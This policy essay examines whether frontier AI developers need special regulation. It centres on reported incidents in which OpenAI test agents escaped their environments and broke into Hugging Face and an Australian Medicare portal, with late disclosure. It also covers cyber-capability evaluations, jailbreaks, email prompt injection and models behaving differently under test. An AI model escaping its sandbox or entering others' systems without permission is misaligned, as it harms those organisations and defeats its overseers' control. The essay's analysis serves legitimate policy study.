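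Hugging Face was the main victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the intruders reached internal datasets and several service credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. The only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

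At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports. He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is right that the conduct was serious, but the substitution also adds criminal intent, which a prosecutor would lack in the actual case. A company commits a crime through its people, and if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to help OpenAI, the employee's intent would count as the company's. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it has no criminal intent to attribute to anyone.

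Prosecutors would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Justice Department expects prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have ordered or suggested the break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

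Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI should escape legal consequences when Robert Morris did not. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and unintentionally crashed thousands of computers. He was convicted, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the statute required intent to access the computers, not intent to cause damage. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, whereas on the published evidence OpenAI's staff intended their models to stay in the environment where they were running.

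The Act also has a clause about recklessness. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an alert by three lawyers, argues that a company could face liability under it if it deliberately switched off safety guardrails while leaving a network connection in place. This describes the July test fairly well. But recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage, so the difficulty shifts to showing that the access was intentional.

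A more promising argument for prosecutors is that a company cannot keep claiming to be surprised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. OpenAI already had some warning by July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the company's technical findings dates the underlying behaviour to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) found in the same document that the company had failed to act on several signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

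Knowing that something may happen is different from intending it, and American criminal law often treats people as knowing a result when they are practically certain of it. OpenAI has since searched the records of billions of test and training runs, and has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A person starting one run has little reason to expect a break-in, but those managing the whole programme can expect one eventually. Courts usually consider the particular act, so a conviction over Hugging Face looks unlikely. It would be easier to get one if managers learned that a specific set-up let agents escape and then used it again.

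European law has much the same gap. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems can make a company liable for poor supervision, but only when a person under its authority has committed an offence.

### Civil claims and official inquiries

Negligence fits the facts better, because it requires no intent. Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would have acted on the warnings and watched the test more closely. OpenAI would probably reply that flaws in Hugging Face's software contributed, and that American courts often refuse compensation for financial loss without injury or property damage. Suing under the federal computer-crime statute would not avoid this dispute, because the statute bars civil claims for negligent software design. Somebody also has to bring the case, but Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on the investigation.

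Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit that was not involved in the incident, was the first to sue. On 29 September 2026 it asked a San Francisco court for an order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. It is not seeking damages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, explains that the group relies on California's anti-hacking law and on AB 316, a state law that bars developers from defending themselves by saying that their AI caused the harm on its own. AB 316 helps claimants, but it only removes that defence. The group must still prove that the access was knowing, as the anti-hacking law requires, and that the hack injured it. It says it was injured because it had to divert staff and money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

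Bonta, who can sue without having suffered a loss, filed California's suit seven weeks later. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he argues in the nuisance claim that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before, and in 2017 one upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous. But those companies were selling a product to the public, whereas the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion was never for sale. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has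 found.

The state wants an injunction, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than that in a day on reviewing its records for misbehaving agents. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the penalties.

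So far, the federal government has mostly requested information. The FTC was already investigating AI companies when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September and two weeks later demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The legal test is whether the companies' conduct was unfair or deceptive to consumers. That test fits a false promise of safety better than a break-in at another company. In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into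 Hugging Face Breach*.

The states have been quicker to act. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer-protection law, and 15 states jointly demanded an explanation. At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, including children, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those suits concern a product on sale, not the July test.

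### The Medicare portal and late disclosure

Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government messages tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

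The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time, though some press reports said July. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after the review that followed the Hugging Face incident, but the company did not write to the agency responsible until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first read the message nearly 36 hours later. The government was responsible for part of the delay, since the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. But OpenAI sent that email 83 days after the intrusion and had known about the breach for the last 29 of those days.

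The agent had seen internal file names and unpublished statistics, but no patient records. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to establish the facts first and should have written sooner. The delay mattered because the victim had no other way to find out. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In America, Anthropic's models entered three organisations during tests, and two of them had not noticed.

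Most laws on reporting data breaches would not have helped, because they require the organisation that holds the data to report, and usually only when the data is personal. In this case that organisation was the victim, and the data was not personal. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident and called for better rules on sharing information.

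An Australian taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime and whether the law is "fit for purpose", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Like the American statute, Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires intent. The government plans to legislate on AI safety in 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

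### What general law leaves open

General law mostly acts after someone has been harmed. The plaintiffs in the two San Francisco suits seek orders about future conduct, but both suits depend on a break-in that has already happened. This approach is tolerable for a stolen book or a misleading advertisement, since money can repair much of the damage. It works poorly for an accident that no company could afford to pay for, which is one of the main arguments for special rules.

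Existing law also does little to regulate training and testing inside a company. Product liability generally requires a product supplied to others. Deception claims require a misleading statement, so a developer that promised nothing about its internal safety would be harder to sue than one that broke its promises. Computer-crime law applies only once a model has entered somebody else's system, and even then it requires intent, which may be absent. Copyright and European data protection law do govern training directly, but they protect authors and the people whose data a developer uses, and do not address whether the finished model is dangerous.

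The third gap is that general law rarely requires a developer to tell the public what its tests have found until a regulator opens an investigation or a claimant sues. Securities law is a partial exception, because a company that offers shares to the public must warn investors of serious risks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the suit but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. The state also complains that the company still has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

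Frontier development as a whole is therefore not lawless. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion under a copyright statute written long before language models existed, and OpenAI is defending its testing methods in court. Frontier development comes closer to being lawless during the months when a company trains and tests a dangerous model on its own computers and nobody outside has yet been hurt. General law requires no permission and little disclosure during that time, and a few legislatures have only recently passed frontier-specific statutes that cover part of it.

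## Why do some people want special rules for frontier developers?

Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation of frontier developers to begin before a model has hurt anybody. They thought rules on particular uses of AI were valuable but would miss some of the worst dangers, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everyone who will use it or what they will do with it.

### What makes frontier models hard to control

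A developer may not know everything its model can do or how it will behave. Language models have improved suddenly at tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might be good at. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Customers can also give a model abilities that its developer never tested by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. More worryingly, a model might behave well in tests but differently in use, and more testing of the same kind would not help.

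If testers find a dangerous ability, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests. But users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow them and send the attacker its owner's private data. Stricter refusals can block legitimate requests, because the same ability often has both good and bad uses. For example, a company's press office and a propagandist both want persuasive copy.

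The abilities of leading models also spread. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished model is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In November 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and two years later outside researchers published a similarly capable model. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, though later work suggests that such imitations don't match the original. Once a criminal gang or a hostile government has a copy of a model, regulators can do very little.

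This last point is also a problem for the argument. If rivals reproduce a dangerous ability within a year or two, rules for a handful of companies only delay its spread. The delay helps if defenders use it, for instance to repair vulnerable software or make DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders. Anderljung and colleagues admit they are assuming that the strongest models will stay expensive to train. They would put more effort into regulating use and protecting potential victims if millions of people could build such a model.

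### From safety standards to licences

Their proposal has three parts: safety standards, information for regulators, and some means of making companies comply.

Experts from industry, universities and consumer groups would write the standards and keep revising them. At a minimum, a developer would have to assess its model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably the model follows instructions, let outside experts check the results, and keep watching for new risks after release, perhaps with a short reassessment every three months. The results would determine how the developer could release the model. At one extreme, a chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restrictions. At the other, if an assistant could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the assistant and should consider deleting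 it. Assessors would compare what people can do with each model to what they can already do without it, so a model that repeated widely available instructions would add little risk.

Regulators would get their information from company reports, audits and whistleblowers. They would have to guard it well, since details of how a model works and what it can do would be valuable to thieves.

Anderljung and colleagues doubt that voluntary certification would be enough to ensure compliance. A supervisory authority could publish the names of companies that broke the standards, fine them and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. Those penalties follow a breach, whereas a company would need a licence before it developed or deployed a model. A deployment licence would work rather like the approval of a new drug. Development licences are less common, but the United States requires special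 certificates for experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for covering development, because it happened during an internal test, where a deployment licence would not have applied.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and wanted it only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate. They also worried that regulation could slow safety research, concentrate power in the licensed companies, or give a corrupt or authoritarian government a new means of control. Developers might also move abroad to avoid the rules. One answer is to apply the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever the company trained it. This would work for products, but not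 for models that a company only tests internally in another country.

### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

Anderljung and colleagues propose rules only for models that could do harm so serious that remedies afterwards would be insufficient. Economists make a related argument about incentives. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has good reason to prevent it, but little financial reason to care about damage beyond the value of what it owns, because it cannot pay more than that. Lawyers and economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

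Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to train a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $1 billion would halve the risk. Suppose also that the courts would take everything the company owned if the accident happened.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $10 billion | $100 million |
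| Expected loss at a 0.5% risk | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Expected saving from the precaution | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The precaution saves society five times what it costs, but the company would lose money on it, so a manager who looked only at the accounts would refuse it. Stricter liability wouldn't change that decision, because the company already stands to lose everything, but a rule requiring the precaution would.

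The argument is weaker for richer companies. With the same odds, the precaution saves a company 0.5% of its worth, so it pays for itself if the company is worth at least $200 billion. Google's parent company is worth far more than that. But a company might also expect to win in court, since the victims would have to prove that its model caused the harm and that it is legally liable. If it put their chance of success at one in five, the precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate accidents, because insurers would charge careless developers more, but insurers could not cover $1 trillion either.

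The conclusion also depends on the 1%, which nobody has measured. If the true chance were one in 10,000, halving it would save society only $50 million, and a law that forced the company to spend $1 billion would be a mistake. The regulator would also have to know that the precaution works. So the argument is a reason to distrust liability when the possible harm is enormous, but it doesn't establish how likely the harm is or what a law should require.

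### Rules that produce evidence

One response is to start with rules that would help answer those questions. In September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier frontier safety bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic and policy leaders to organise a study. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and proposed what it calls "evidence-generating policy".

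Legislators who act only after observing harm may act too late, so a report by Bommasani and colleagues supports also using evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. But companies hold much of the relevant information and disclose it unevenly. The report therefore recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices and tests, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who examine models, and that the state set up a system for reporting accidents. Regulators could then see which harms occur and whether existing agencies can deal with them. The evidence might justify stricter rules, or show that some feared accidents are rare.

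Reporting rules are attractive because people can support them without agreeing about the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is one in a million should both want to know how often models escape from their test environments. Public reports have been a poor guide to this so far. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of its known losses of control.

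Still, reports depend on how well a company monitors itself. A developer that searches its records carefully will report more accidents than one that hardly looks, so it may seem more dangerous. This is a good reason to combine reporting with audits. Disclosure also works best when small accidents come before large ones. If the first serious accident were a catastrophe, the evidence would arrive too late, which is the main reason to require approval in advance.

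The report warns that early choices about a technology are hard to reverse, citing the development of the internet, and so argues for building in safety early. The difficulty of reversing early choices is also a reason to be careful with the first statute, since a badly chosen rule can last too. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to be able to revise their thresholds, and even to replace the measure a threshold is based on.

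### Broad principles or detailed rules

A legislature that decides to regulate must choose how precise to be. It could require developers to make their systems "safe and secure", or it could prescribe a particular test and how to run it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls the first approach principle-based and the second rule-based, and treats them as two ends of a spectrum. Detailed rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to satisfy the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better to new circumstances, but companies are less sure what the law requires, and enforcement costs more.

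The July test shows why a detailed rule can fail. A law could have required developers to run dangerous tests in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI says it did that, and its models got out anyway. If the law had instead required OpenAI to keep the test secure, a regulator could have argued that the company should have acted on its earlier warnings. OpenAI would have had to defend its overall judgement, though it could have complained that nobody had told it in advance what "secure" meant.

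Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. They base this on several assumptions, including that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, more detailed rules may be preferable.

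Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's and that regulators lack expertise and access to information. Under those conditions a broad principle is risky, because the company will interpret it and the regulator may not be able to tell whether the interpretation is reasonable. They therefore call for regulators to build expertise urgently. A legislature that adopted the principles without hiring experts would have something close to self-regulation.

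### The evidence of 2026

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues did not think any general-purpose model yet had the dangerous capabilities they feared. That is no longer a safe assumption for cyberattacks. Some of the best public evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began as the Frontier AI Taskforce.

AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. To take it over, an attacker must complete 32 steps, beginning with exploring the network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed the strongest models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It took over the whole network in 3 of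 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also sets shorter puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden "flag". No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones too, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could be luck. But the new version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

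These networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody gave it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. It is now building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

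OpenAI has made a stronger claim about its own model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of danger defined in its *Preparedness Framework*. It confirmed the designation, its first at that level, on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

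OpenAI makes the designation itself. An internal group advises on safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result, because a Critical rating obliges OpenAI to spend more on security but also advertises how powerful the model is.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, supports part of the claim. It compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Irregular concluded that an attacker using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, barely above Sol's 51%. AISI's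 simulations do not test evasion, which an attacker needs most where someone is watching the network. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since "well-protected" and "fully hardened" may mean different things, but Irregular's is more cautious.

In its 2025 evaluations, AISI also found that openly released models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and it has since found smaller gaps. This fits the prediction that abilities spread quickly. But the finding covers progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warns that it does not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

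All these tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. They do not measure how often criminals will get access to such a model, how much damage they will do, or how much defenders will gain by using the same models to find and repair flaws first. They also provide no basis for the 1% in the invented example. The intrusion into Hugging Face adds some evidence that the tests lack, because the target was a real company and nobody had told the models to attack it. But it was a single intrusion with limited damage, far short of a catastrophe. The tests cited here also concern only computer attacks, and skill at those is weak evidence of a model's usefulness to someone making a biological weapon.

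### Developers who ask for rules

Some of the people asking for regulation work for the companies it would bind. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements because it was concerned that AI could accelerate its own development (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) sets out the company's position. He wants the duties to depend on what a model can do, and to include common tests, independent assessment, stronger security and the reporting of accidents. He says they should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, not to startups or researchers far behind them. He also wants Congress to create shared ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors on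 their own. Lehane says AI systems are not doing this yet.

OpenAI was more critical of state rules in August 2025, when it warned Newsom that a patchwork of them could "slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). Lehane now lists SB 53, California's frontier statute, among the laws OpenAI has supported, but the company lobbied against it before it passed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to extend the statute to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing.

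The first of two obvious selfish explanations is that OpenAI wanted to look responsible after its models broke into another company. This may explain some of the timing, but not all of it, because OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework on 3 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The other is that expensive rules keep competitors out. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI wanted could become a "moat" around established developers. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". Lehane's exemption for small developers answers part of this objection, but a company about to reach the frontier would still have to pay for independent assessments and monitoring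 just as it began to threaten OpenAI's position.

Kimura also thinks that the protections may be necessary, and that both things can be true. This seems right, because a rule proposed from a selfish motive can still be a good one. The motive does give legislators reason to check the details, above all where the threshold lies, who chooses the assessors and which accidents count. Some of OpenAI's proposals would plainly bind OpenAI itself. Lehane wants developers to give prompt written notice when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security and reaches its protected systems. OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach would probably have broken such a rule.

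Employees have made a different argument, about competition. In late July, 1,134 people at the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and by the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories say that AI research may soon be automated and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They also say that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they neither ask anyone to slow down now nor propose a statute.

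If they are right about the pressure, a rule that binds every competitor could help even a company that wants to be careful. That company may be willing to delay a model for six months if its rivals must do the same, but not if they will use the time to overtake it. Unlike the unpayable-harm argument, this one doesn't depend on the company ignoring part of the risk.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter and an outsider's count of its signatures. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. A notable share of the companies' leaders signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape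 its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The wording is mild enough for people with very different fears to accept it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that it was "softpedaling". He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether their bridge will collapse and begin by praising the better commutes. thezvi replies that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed so many people to sign. He may be right, but because the wording is vague, readers can learn little from a signature about how dangerous the signatory thinks AI is.

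People outside the companies have made similar demands. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state frontier laws wrote, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" that can prevent a catastrophe, and called on the companies to work together on this. One of the OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" pointed out that competitors who agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law. Even a voluntary slowdown might therefore need the government's permission.

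## Why do others want frontier development left alone?

Opponents of special rules for frontier developers disagree about how much new law they would accept. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would rely on general law and voluntary standards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept new rules on how people use AI and would require developers to disclose more, but they oppose licences to build or release models. The premises behind these two positions differ so much that a rebuttal of one may not answer the other.

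### The burden of proof

Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technology without first asking for approval. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares two starting points for policy to traffic lights. Under the precautionary principle, the light is red until the innovator shows that a product is safe, while under permissionless innovation it is green until somebody shows that the product is unsafe. He accepts that many hybrids exist, but thinks it crucial which of the two the law starts closer to. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo and Russell place the burden on those who would restrict AI to make a compelling case.

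There are good arguments for this default. An agency that wants to avoid blame will refuse too often, because the victims of a harmful product complain, while the people who would have benefited from a blocked one never find out. Developers also cannot prove that a general-purpose model will never hurt anybody. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that would have made innovators show that an innovation "does not cause harm". If a court took that standard literally, neither an AI developer nor a kitchen knife manufacturer could meet it.

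But a burden of proof is fair only if the side that bears it can get the evidence. Frontier developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, including test results. Someone who agrees with Thierer that restrictions need a compelling case therefore has a reason to support mandatory disclosure, because without it nobody outside the companies could make that case, even if it were true.

Thierer's default also depends on society learning from its mistakes, which it cannot safely do if one of them is a catastrophe. He allows exceptions. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". The tests and break-ins of 2026 come close to meeting that condition for computer attacks, but the public evidence for most other feared catastrophes does not.

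### Rules on uses or rules on models

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the best-known case for regulating how AI is used. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. Their argument about regulation starts from the claim that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which a model usually lacks.

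Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password. He collects personal details from social media, picks a target, has a model write a persuasive email, and then uses the stolen password. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The model cannot distinguish the attacker's request for an email from a marketing department's, so a developer who makes it refuse will obstruct the marketing department, and the attacker will reword his request. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would screen orders for dangerous materials to defend against biological weapons.

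People who want frontier development left alone are especially critical of "nonproliferation", which means limiting the number of people who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open releases. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and falling training costs make it harder to enforce against everyone else. If only a few companies may build models, thousands of products will share the same flaws. Computer worms spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Windows. Restrictions can also deprive defenders of useful tools. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software, and a model trained to be useless at finding flaws could not help with that.

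They also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe among these beliefs. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

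In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took up Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but thought that its dangers, some unknown even to its developers, justified extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on undemonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. If rivals can match the leading models within months, restrictions will delay the dangers by only that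 long, and governments would do better to focus on what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them.

The reply is more moderate than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider American chip export controls a modest intervention, and they think voluntary testing before release could help by giving defenders more time. They also regret that the federal government has done so little about transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which they say both camps support. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended much the same measures. The two camps disagree mainly about licences and bans on release.

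The break-in at Hugging Face poses a problem for a policy that regulates only uses, because it happened during a test, with no customer and no malicious user. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove itself in less critical settings before anybody gave it access to important decisions, but nobody gave OpenAI's models access to Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Hugging Face's own defences caught the intruder and limited the damage, which is an example of resilience. But the Australian agency did not notice when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice either.

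Their email example is also dated. In it, the attacker combines the harmless pieces and the model sees only one of them. In the British government's simulated network attacks, a single model carries out the whole sequence. That model has much more context than one asked only to write an email, which weakens the point about context. But the point still holds in part, because the model cannot tell whether the network's owner has agreed to the attack, as the clients of security testers do.

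A stronger reply is that building resilience takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that the American government is bad at the long-term spending and coordination that resilience requires. If so, a delay of a few months is worthwhile, provided someone uses the time to fix vulnerable systems such as hospital software.

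### Capture and fixed costs

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves, because it can keep out competitors. Critics of frontier rules expect this to happen in AI because large companies have the staff and expertise to help write the rules. They also argue that many compliance costs are nearly the same for every company, which burdens the smallest most.

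Suppose a law requires an annual audit and report that cost $1 million whatever the size of the company.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Cost of the audit and report | $1 million | $1 million |
| Share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Share of revenue if companies under $500 million are exempt | 0% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the small company pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. That could easily wipe out the small company's profit while barely affecting the large company's. Some frontier statutes have a revenue threshold, which spares the small company this cost. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would pay 0.2%, which is ten times the large company's share but still bearable.

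Revenue is a misleading measure of what a young AI company can afford, though, because most of its money may come from investors. A company with $5 million in revenue might spend $200 million on training a model. The audit costs that company 20% of its revenue but only 0.5% of its training budget, so it can afford to comply, and an exemption might leave a dangerous model outside the law.

Licences raise a different problem, because their main drawback is delay. If a regulator takes six months to approve a model, an established company can keep earning money from its existing products, while a new company may run out of cash. A revenue threshold would exempt the newcomer only until it became large enough to be a serious competitor. This is the best version of the capture argument, and it applies to licences much more than to reports.

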